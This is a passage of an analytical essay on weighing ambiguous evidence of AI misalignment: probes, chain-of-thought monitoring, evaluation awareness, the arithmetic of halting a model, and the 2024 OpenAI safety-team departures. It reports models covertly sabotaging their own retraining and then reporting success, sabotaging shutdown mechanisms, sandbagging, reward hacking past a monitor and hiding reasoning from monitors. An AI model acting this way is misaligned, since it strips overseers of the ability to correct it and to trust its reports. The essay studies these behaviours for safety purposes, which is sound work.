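Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that after the first alarm, a second follows 95% of the time in misaligned models and 80% in harmless ones. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of misalignment by only about 1.2, raising the probability from 25% to 28%.

The shared cause may be the model's task, as with Agent-4's alignment research, or the researchers' tools. Two probes trained on the same examples will make many of the same mistakes. The second probe our researcher wanted to build would have been much more useful if she had trained it on different data.

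### Incriminating reasoning and missing reasoning

A chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it may leave out much of the computation behind the answer. It still looks like more direct evidence than a probe score because anyone can read it.

Researchers have tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by giving them a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that the hint often changed the answer, but the written reasoning acknowledged it in only 20–30% of cases. Some people have taken these omissions as a sign of concealment, but they might equally occur because written reasoning is always an incomplete record. Nobody has established how often an honest model would fail to mention a hint.

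A written plan to deceive is much stronger evidence than an omission. Smith and colleagues think it is generally safe to label a transcript as deceptive if it contains an explicit statement of intent, at least for current models. The remaining doubt is whether the plan is the model's own, because a model writing as a dishonest character may produce that character's thoughts.

### Role-play and confusion in constructed tests

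That doubt affects most behavioural tests. Models seldom deceive people spontaneously in a laboratory, so researchers invent situations in which deception would achieve something. In one example that Smith and colleagues examine, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is safe. The test counts a false reassurance as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one, but it also narrated its posture and expression, starting with "I snap to attention". It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to fool anyone.

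Conflicting instructions can also produce behavior that resembles deception. In another test, researchers asked Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller models, a question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and instructed it to reply with a single letter. Gemma frequently chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to frustrate the user. A model trying to deceive someone wouldn't normally announce it, so Gemma was more likely trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

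A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, although it dropped more obviously fictional roles as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. If it had come to believe that it was Qwen, its false answers were not lies.

Shutdown tests can be ambiguous when the task is badly specified. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, and the researchers who found this took it as a sign of self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues cite a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. For a company this is still a defect, but clearer instructions might fix it, whereas they wouldn't fix a model that had a settled aim of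 staying on.

Scoring these tests adds more uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues kept the same model responses and changed only the AI judge and the rules for applying its scores, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Some tests produce behaviour that is harder to explain away. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models in a fictional project at an AI company, run by a team that included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The project was about to retrain a model in a way that would reduce its capacity for introspection. In the backstory, the team's AI agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced a file so that the training would run normally but change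 nothing, then reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

Gemini interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of those. Only one of the other 11 models interfered covertly, and only in a single run, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the training openly. Simple confusion is a poor explanation for Gemini's behaviour, since it understood its instructions, worked around them and left the workaround out of its report. But it may have been role-playing, because the prompt gave it two months of history on the project and a grievance. The researchers had also refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

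### Incidents in training and use

Incidents involve actions with real effects, so they don't raise the question of whether a model would behave the same way outside an invented scenario. Researchers learn of them from logs, monitoring alarms or complaints. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to make him change his mind.

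People can still disagree about why a model misbehaved. The most common innocent explanation for incidents in training is that the model was reward hacking out of habit, without any lasting hidden goal. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to hide its bias or training had given it a habit of criticising some applicants without any plan.

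Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. To find out which, you would have to see whether it gives up or tries something else when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, to tell a habit from a strategy, researchers need to rerun an incident with the reward, the monitor or the instructions changed, and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

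Investigators often can't reproduce an incident. The outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, for example, had six days and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues note. An incident also happens once, under conditions nobody designed. The company usually fixes the fault that allowed it as quickly as possible, which is sensible but may remove the conditions investigators would need to reproduce.

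### Why a clean result is weak evidence too

Ambiguity gives managers an innocent explanation for every warning, but it also undermines the tests they rely on to say a model is safe.

A pass looks the same whether or not misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if they do. If the earlier probe, with its 5% false-alarm rate, catches 90% of misaligned models, then 10 misaligned models and 855 harmless ones out of the 1,000 pass, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If misaligned models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the probe catches only 20% of them, then 80 pass along with the same 855 harmless ones, and a pass lowers the probability only to nearly 9%.

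Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes this a practical concern. In 2025 Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of prompts from a well-known honesty test and asked what job the prompts' author probably had. The model very often guessed AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real businesses. In the 2026 sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 of 20, and no other company's model did so in more than 2. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down, so they are probably minimums.

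It is harder to say how this awareness changes a model's behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. The difference is too small to mean much, as Lynch and colleagues say. Awareness might make a misaligned model behave better, to pass the test, or a harmless model behave worse, because it thinks it is in a story. It can therefore weaken the evidence from both reassuring and alarming results.

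Small samples also make the evidence ambiguous. If a model sabotages nothing in 20 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval for its sabotage rate still extends to 16%.

Monitoring the chain of thought could compensate for some of this if the reasoning stays readable. Cooney and colleagues found that an AI judge reading it achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on their model organisms, far better than the probes. They caution that this result partly reflects their method, because they selected only models whose reasoning revealed the lie, which excluded any model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

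A model's written reasoning could become less informative in several ways. Models are getting better at doing tasks without writing anything down, and future ones may reason in numbers instead of words, as Agent-4 does. Training can also teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its text. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment that penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and the model seems to have learned to hide its intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic of training that accidentally put similar pressure on the chain of thought. After such an accident, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it might come from a model with nothing to hide or from one that has learned to leave suspicious thoughts out.

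### Scheming models and signing apes

The best-known sceptics of scheming experiments also work at the UK AI Security Institute. Summerfield and colleagues compare these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest sentence had 16 signs and consisted of repeated demands for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

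The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, didn't ask how often such things would happen by chance, and badly wanted a particular answer. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They cite the story that GPT-4 lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get past a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. They also discuss a widely cited study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the models underperformed after researchers had instructed or trained them to.

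Summerfield and colleagues' best argument is that an experiment's cover story can make its result seem alarming. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. If the conflict is between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, this looks like self-preservation. They point out that one could run the same experiment by asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

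The researchers who run the tests concede much of this. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the two companies' tests of each other's models in the summer of 2025, called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature". The researchers saw concerning behaviour from every model in simulations but judged none of them egregiously misaligned. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures, so their rates can't show how common the behaviour is in normal use or rank one model against another. They aim to find concrete examples that developers can then measure and guard against. Contrived scenarios are acceptable for that purpose, as they are in car crash tests.

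Their methods also answer some of the complaints. They ran the sabotage scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, reported how often each outcome occurred and published all 240 transcripts. Ten of the models never sabotaged the work covertly, which counts in their favour because a scenario that simply instructed models to misbehave should have worked on more of them. They haven't fully answered the objection about role-play, and it is hard to see how any simulated test could.

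A model that is only role-playing can still do real damage. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster tells us little about how he behaves at home. But an actor can tell when the play is over, and his props are harmless, whereas an AI agent may have permission to edit real code while it misjudges whether the situation is real. If Gemini sabotaged the project because it was playing a part, it is less likely to have a lasting hidden goal, but it might still fill a file with zeros if a company gave it the same permissions over a real training run.

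## How much evidence should it take to halt a model?

The committee members who voted to keep using Agent-4 had heard the same evidence as those who voted against. They may have thought misalignment was less likely. Even people who agree on how likely it is can disagree about whether to halt, because the decision also depends on the benefits and drawbacks of halting.

### When a halt is worth its cost

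Let p be the probability that the model is misaligned, L the loss if a misaligned model continues, r the share of that loss that a halt would avert, and C the cost of halting. C includes lost revenue, a smaller lead over competitors and a delay to whatever good the model would have done, and the company pays it whether or not the model turns out to be misaligned. Halting is worth it when

p × r × L > C

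which is the same as saying that p must exceed C / (r × L).

Suppose that C = 1 and L = 50, so letting a misaligned model continue is 50 times as bad as halting. A halt would rarely avert the whole loss, since the company might restart with the fault still there. If a halt averts 40% of the loss (r = 0.4), the probability of misalignment needed to justify it is 1 / (0.4 × 50), or 5%. If it averts only 2% (r = 0.02), because a rival would soon build the same thing, the threshold is 100%, and halting even a certainly misaligned model would only break even.

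Suppose the researcher with the 40 transcripts and her manager both put the probability at 25%, the figure worked out earlier for an alarm from a rather unreliable probe. She thinks r is 0.4, so she expects a halt to avert a loss of 5 at a cost of 1. He thinks r is 0.02, so he expects a halt to avert a loss of only 0.25. Better evidence won't make them agree, because even if a new result raised the probability to 90%, he would expect one to avert only 0.9, which is less than it costs.

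They might also disagree about L. Much of the harm from a misaligned model could fall on people outside the company, while the company bears most of the cost of halting. A manager who counts only the company's own losses might put L at 10, which raises the threshold from 5% to 25% even if he agrees with her about everything else.

### The rivalry argument

The manager who puts r at 0.02 thinks a halt would achieve almost nothing because a competitor would go ahead anyway. This is true only if the rival is close behind, unwilling to stop and no safer than the company, and the company couldn't regain its lead.

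Anthropic uses a version of this argument. Its original scaling policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

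Whether a rival is close enough to matter depends on the length of the halt. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months. On those figures, a company could lose its lead by halting for several months, but probably not by halting for two weeks.

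Even a six-week delay may set a company back less than it seems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. In Lifland's model, applying this rule throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The researcher's managers refused her a single two-week wait. These estimates come from one forecasting model, but they suggest that a manager who cites the race as a reason to refuse two weeks should say how much of the lead he expects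 to lose.

It is harder to tell whether rivals would stop. Shapira's *Special Report* reproduces an interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country would pause. He answered "I think so". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all expressed support when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, but that President Trump rejected the idea and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to exclude China. So the premise that rivals would carry on looks stronger for countries than for companies. But it is easy to say you would stop if everyone else did, and nobody has had to keep such a promise.

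*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if other companies don't follow. Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who, according to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks a campaign for careful companies to stop unilaterally would make things worse if the race continued without them. Irving's plan limits that danger because the company wouldn't stay out of the race if its rivals kept going. But he admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

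The premise that the rival is no safer deserves more scrutiny. The researcher's evidence concerns one model, and a competitor's model, trained differently, may not have the same fault. In that case, the customers her company lost by halting would count toward C, but the halt would still avert most of the harm. To put r at 0.02, her manager needs some reason to think the rival's model is misaligned too, and he probably knows much less about that model than about his own. If the rival is more reckless, r could even be negative, and then no amount of evidence would justify a halt. But every company can say this about its competitors, and they can't all be right. A careful company that ignores its own warnings to keep up is also behaving like the reckless rival it is worried about. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without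 comparable ones, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that a company can survive giving up part of its lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him, is sceptical of Anthropic's motives and points out that outsiders can't verify a later six-week delay. But Anthropic was evidently still competitive, since the piece also records that it released further models in September and November and then listed its shares on the Nasdaq.

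A lead could become much harder to regain once each model does most of the work of building the next, because a small advantage would then compound. The rivalry argument is strongest in this situation. But a misaligned model would also do the most damage then, since it could pass its goals to its successors as Agent-4 does, so L rises along with the harm from falling behind.

### What a short halt can buy

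So far the choice has been between halting the model and continuing. The researcher asked for a smaller step, a two-week halt to find out which of the two the company should do.

Suppose p is 4%, just below the 5% threshold. A full halt would cost 1 and avert an average loss of 0.8, so it isn't worth it. But suppose a two-week halt costs 0.1 and allows time for a test that flags 90% of misaligned models and 10% of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 27% and the company should halt fully. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.5% and the company can continue. The test would flag the model 13.2% of the time, so full halts would cost about 0.13 on average and avert an average loss of 0.72. After subtracting the 0.1 for the short halt, the company is about 0.49 better off than if it had continued, so the short halt is worth it even though the evidence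 doesn't justify a full one.

A test that can't change the decision is worth nothing, even if it costs little. If a test fired on 60% of misaligned models and 50% of harmless ones, an alarm would raise the probability of misalignment only from 4% to 4.8%, and the company would continue whatever the result. Deception probes did about this badly on lies that models had learned in training. A researcher who wants a halt therefore needs to explain which results would change the decision and how likely they are. Our researcher had a reasonable answer, since she wanted to design tasks on which the harmless and the worrying explanations predicted different behaviour.

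If her manager believes r is 0.02, no test result could take him past his threshold, so his only reason to run one would be to help fix the model. It would help to ask him beforehand what result would make him halt. If he can't name one, they are arguing about the rivalry, and more work on the probe won't change his mind.

Sometimes no good test exists. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote a much shorter chain of thought when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Two more weeks of the same tests probably wouldn't have made them more certain. In such cases, a company has to act on its current estimate of the probability of misalignment, restrict what the model can do, or halt for long enough to invent a better test,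 which could take years.

People disagree about how long a halt should last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone to a significant degree, and compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The economist Robin Hanson, in *This Time Is Always Different* on Overcoming Bias, objects that people learn most of what they know about AI from experience with it, so they wouldn't learn much during a pause. His objection is fair if all work stops, but much weaker if the company keeps the model off its systems while researchers experiment on it, because they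 still gain experience with the model.

### Who has to prove what

People who can't agree on how likely a model is to be misaligned need a rule for what happens in the meantime. The model could continue until worried researchers show that it is unsafe, or it could stay halted until the company shows that it is safe.

Both rules set a threshold for the probability of misalignment. Requiring the researcher to show that misalignment is more likely than not sets it at 50%, which makes sense only if a halt would avert a loss about twice as large as the one it causes. Requiring the company to show that the probability is below 1% makes sense if the averted loss would be 100 times as large. People tend to defend their choice of rule as common sense or good scientific practice, and seldom say how they think the two losses compare.

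The usual defence of the "show it is unsafe" standard is that societies let most new technologies go ahead without proof that they are safe. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, uses this point to put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium on AI research. Letting a technology go ahead by default is sensible where failures are small and people can learn from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a similar position on AI development as a whole. He says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

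Proof that a model is misaligned may not arrive in time. A deceptive model would try to avoid supplying it, and the clearest evidence might be a disaster. Companies also have an interest in asking for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads to systematic neglect of certain risks, and that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It still wants policy to rest on evidence, so it proposes that the first rules make companies produce it, which resembles what the researcher was asking for. The burden of proof can also shift under pressure, as it did for the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and found that they had to prove it would fail.

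The opposite approach, called affirmative safety, puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator, using evidence about a model's outputs, internals and training. One reason to put the burden on developers is that they know more than regulators, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out. Something similar applies inside a company. The managers who want to deploy a model control the computing power, access and staff time that a worried researcher would need to prove her case, so if the burden is on her, they can block her by withholding them.

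But it may be impossible to show that an advanced model is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the available arguments into four types. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. Trustworthiness is hard to establish because misaligned models can pass tests too. If they usually recognise a test, as in the earlier calculation, passing it lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to nearly 9%, and no company could get below 1% that way. If the developer relies on AI advisers, it has to show that they are trustworthy as well.

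The control argument is the most promising, because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. *Safety Cases* defines a safety case for a particular setting, so a company that can't show its model is safe with full access to the company's code might still show that it is safe on an isolated machine with no permission to change anything. The researcher's managers could have deployed the model on those terms on Monday. It would have been less useful, but nobody would have had to prove or disprove that it was misaligned.

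A company can also promise to halt without saying who must prove what. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a score of 25% to a company's pledge to pause development if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. The review calls the pledge clear but says it should be linked to definite thresholds, so that the decision to pause is unambiguous. Without them, managers can look at the evidence first and then decide that the risk is sufficiently mitigated.

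### False alarms and GPT-2

A company that halts a model at a low probability of misalignment will usually find that nothing was wrong. If the probability is 5%, this will happen 19 times out of 20.

Halting on every alarm can still be a good policy when three in four alarms are false. The unreliable probe from earlier gave 360 alarms per 1,000 models, of which 90 were genuine. If r is 0.4, halting every time causes 360 units of loss and averts 1,800. If r is 0.02, it averts only 90, so the company should ignore the probe.

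This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect managers' response to the next warning. Managers who have halted five times for nothing will be less inclined to halt a sixth time, and they may not consider whether five false alarms were to be expected. So a researcher has some reason to save her credibility for a stronger case. But if everyone does this, managers hear only about the strongest evidence and conclude that the weaker signs don't exist. Attaching a probability to the warning would help. A researcher who called a model dangerous will look foolish if it turns out to be fine, but that outcome wouldn't refute an estimate of a 10% chance of misalignment.

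GPT-2 is probably the false alarm that people in AI cite most often. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model, which wrote convincing fake news, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because of concerns about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a wise precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

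Both sides have since cited GPT-2's staged release. Sceptics say OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, got a great deal of attention, and then released it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and later released it with guardrails. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had played the media "like a fiddle", and pointed to GPT-2 as the precedent. Defenders can answer that staged release was an easy way to find out whether the fears were justified, and that a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary. The Decoder also argues that the cases differ, because Mythos had found thousands of real vulnerabilities. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, cybersecurity experts agreed that its capabilities mattered, though some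 doubted the most alarming claims.

The defenders have the better argument about the decision, and I think most people who read the arithmetic would agree. But the sceptics are right about the decision's effect.

Seven years later, people still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a model is dangerous. It is an odd precedent for warnings about misalignment, since OpenAI feared people would misuse GPT-2 and never suggested that it had goals of its own.

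### Guesses, extreme losses and precaution

This arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody can measure. If p is somewhere between 2% and 20% and r between 0.1 and 0.4, then with L = 50 a halt would avert an expected loss of anywhere from 0.1 to 4, compared with the 1 lost by halting. The formula doesn't settle whether to halt, but it does show which estimate is worth arguing about, and a company may learn more from that than from a single answer that looks precise.

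Extreme losses cause a worse problem. Someone who thinks a misaligned model could kill everyone might put L at 100,000. With r at 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, and no test could show that a frontier model was below it. The company would have to halt every model, with or without the 40 transcripts. C can also be enormous. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A delay might therefore lead to millions of deaths or let a dictatorship control the world. If both sides use such extreme values, the result depends almost entirely on which catastrophe each person finds easier to imagine.

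Hanson argues from the historical record that people have often blocked big changes for fear of huge losses, and that on average this has gone badly for the places that did it. He would need concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad. The record is a reasonable place to start, although it can't include any change that ended in extinction. The researcher is also better able to meet his demand than someone with a general fear of AI, because in a dozen of her 40 transcripts the model cheated and then reported success, which is a concrete reason to look harder at it.

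Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed. He says it is wrong to think of building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because developers can change the odds. He is right, and a halt is one way to change them, if the company uses the time to find and fix the fault. But managers still have to decide whether to halt based on the current odds, which depend on their earlier choices.

A precautionary rule avoids the guesswork by requiring a halt whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophe. It also prevents managers with a schedule to keep from talking themselves into a smaller r. But nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and halting may carry catastrophic risks of its own. Belrose argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. If so, a rule against all catastrophic risks would forbid both pausing and not pausing.

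Belrose and Hanson mostly argue against a worldwide pause, which would need global enforcement, whereas a company can hold back one model for two weeks without it. But their worry that temporary halts become permanent is still relevant. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that were quickly lifted, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that became indefinite bans. A company can guard against an indefinite halt by setting an end date and agreeing beforehand what the tests must show for the halt to continue, but OpenBrain's alignment team asked for a halt without either.

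## Did the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 have evidence of misalignment?

By May 2024, OpenAI had lost at least eight AI safety researchers within a few months, including both leaders of its team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Many outsiders suspected that the researchers had seen something frightening, and "What did Ilya see?", a question about OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, became a common refrain in the field, according to Fortune (2024). If the researchers had found signs of misalignment and executives had dismissed the evidence, their case would be the nearest real equivalent of the Agent-4 memo.

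The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 complained publicly mostly about computing power, security and whether the company was preparing for more capable models. Those complaints don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI overruled researchers who had ambiguous evidence of misalignment. Of the best-known critics, only one described odd behaviour by a particular model, and he was mainly complaining about a skipped approval.

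### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. They would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods caught the worst problems.

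Other teams at OpenAI worked on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The Superalignment team also experimented on current models, but it mainly studied a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, so it wasn't the obvious team to discover that a product about to be released was misaligned.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, for example, this could mean 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year with most of the 20 arriving at the end. When the team closed about ten months later, OpenAI would have owed it roughly 17 units on the first reading, 4 on the second and 1 on the third. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody ever told the team which reading was right.

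Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20%. That breaks the promise on the first reading, but might not on the third. The sources also made a more damaging claim, that leadership routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for "flex" capacity, the extra computing power researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

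OpenAI could have answered that it was spending the computing power on alignment elsewhere, since its announcement said it expected many teams to contribute, or that most of it would come later. But if either was true, it is odd that nobody told the people who kept asking.

In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But according to one of Kahn's sources, a shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Such a shortage is one of the forms of sidelining described earlier, and it can happen before a researcher has found anything to warn about.

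The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days. One said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so a shortage that began afterwards could look like punishment. If it existed from the start, it would more likely suggest that OpenAI had too few chips and other uses for them. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its share of computing power.

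### What Sutskever and Leike objected to

Sutskever's objections in 2023 seem to have been about Altman. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in *The Atlantic* based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to that article, Sutskever told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at almost any intellectual task. The board had also discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming with it about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. These complaints are about a person's character and about procedure, and they would be serious even if every model OpenAI had built was harmless.

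When Sutskever left in May 2024, he called OpenAI's progress miraculous and said he was confident that it would build AGI safely. Fortune took this as a sign that he was leaving for a personal project and had no safety complaint. A departing founder has many reasons to be polite, so the statement isn't strong evidence that he was content, but it doesn't support the theory that he had seen a dangerous model.

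Leike resigned the same week and was much blunter. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", at times struggling for computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* describes the complaint that Superalignment was meant to be a check on the researchers developing the AI, but Altman and his colleagues gave it too few resources and too little say. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* reported that Leike called leaving one of the hardest things he had done, because he believed the world urgently needs to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

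Leike's evidence was his own experience of running the team, and Kahn's sources supported his account of computing power. He complained about how OpenAI was run and predicted that more capable models would be dangerous if nobody had learned to control them. He didn't describe a test result that leadership had refused to act on.

OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of the company's broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful models towards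 testing models already under development.

According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its main research arm so that they would not be cloistered. This could help, because researchers who sit beside the people training a model may get earlier access to it and have more chances to notice something odd. But Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. A researcher in a larger group has to compete for computing power with colleagues whose projects lead to products, and her manager's main job may be to make the model better at programming. In their answer, Altman and Brockman didn't say how much computing power alignment research would get, although that was the most specific part of Leike's complaint.

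### Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders

Leopold Aschenbrenner was also on the Superalignment team and is the only contributor named in OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

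He gave a longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was badly inadequate to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights or most important research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired instead of warned again. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

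Both sides agree that a document was shared outside OpenAI. They disagree about whether it contained anything confidential, and about whether OpenAI would have forgiven someone else for the same thing if that person hadn't annoyed its leadership. Outsiders could settle the first question by reading the document. To settle the second, they would need to know how OpenAI had treated similar cases, and companies seldom publish that. The dispute over the three dismissals of October 2026 is similar.

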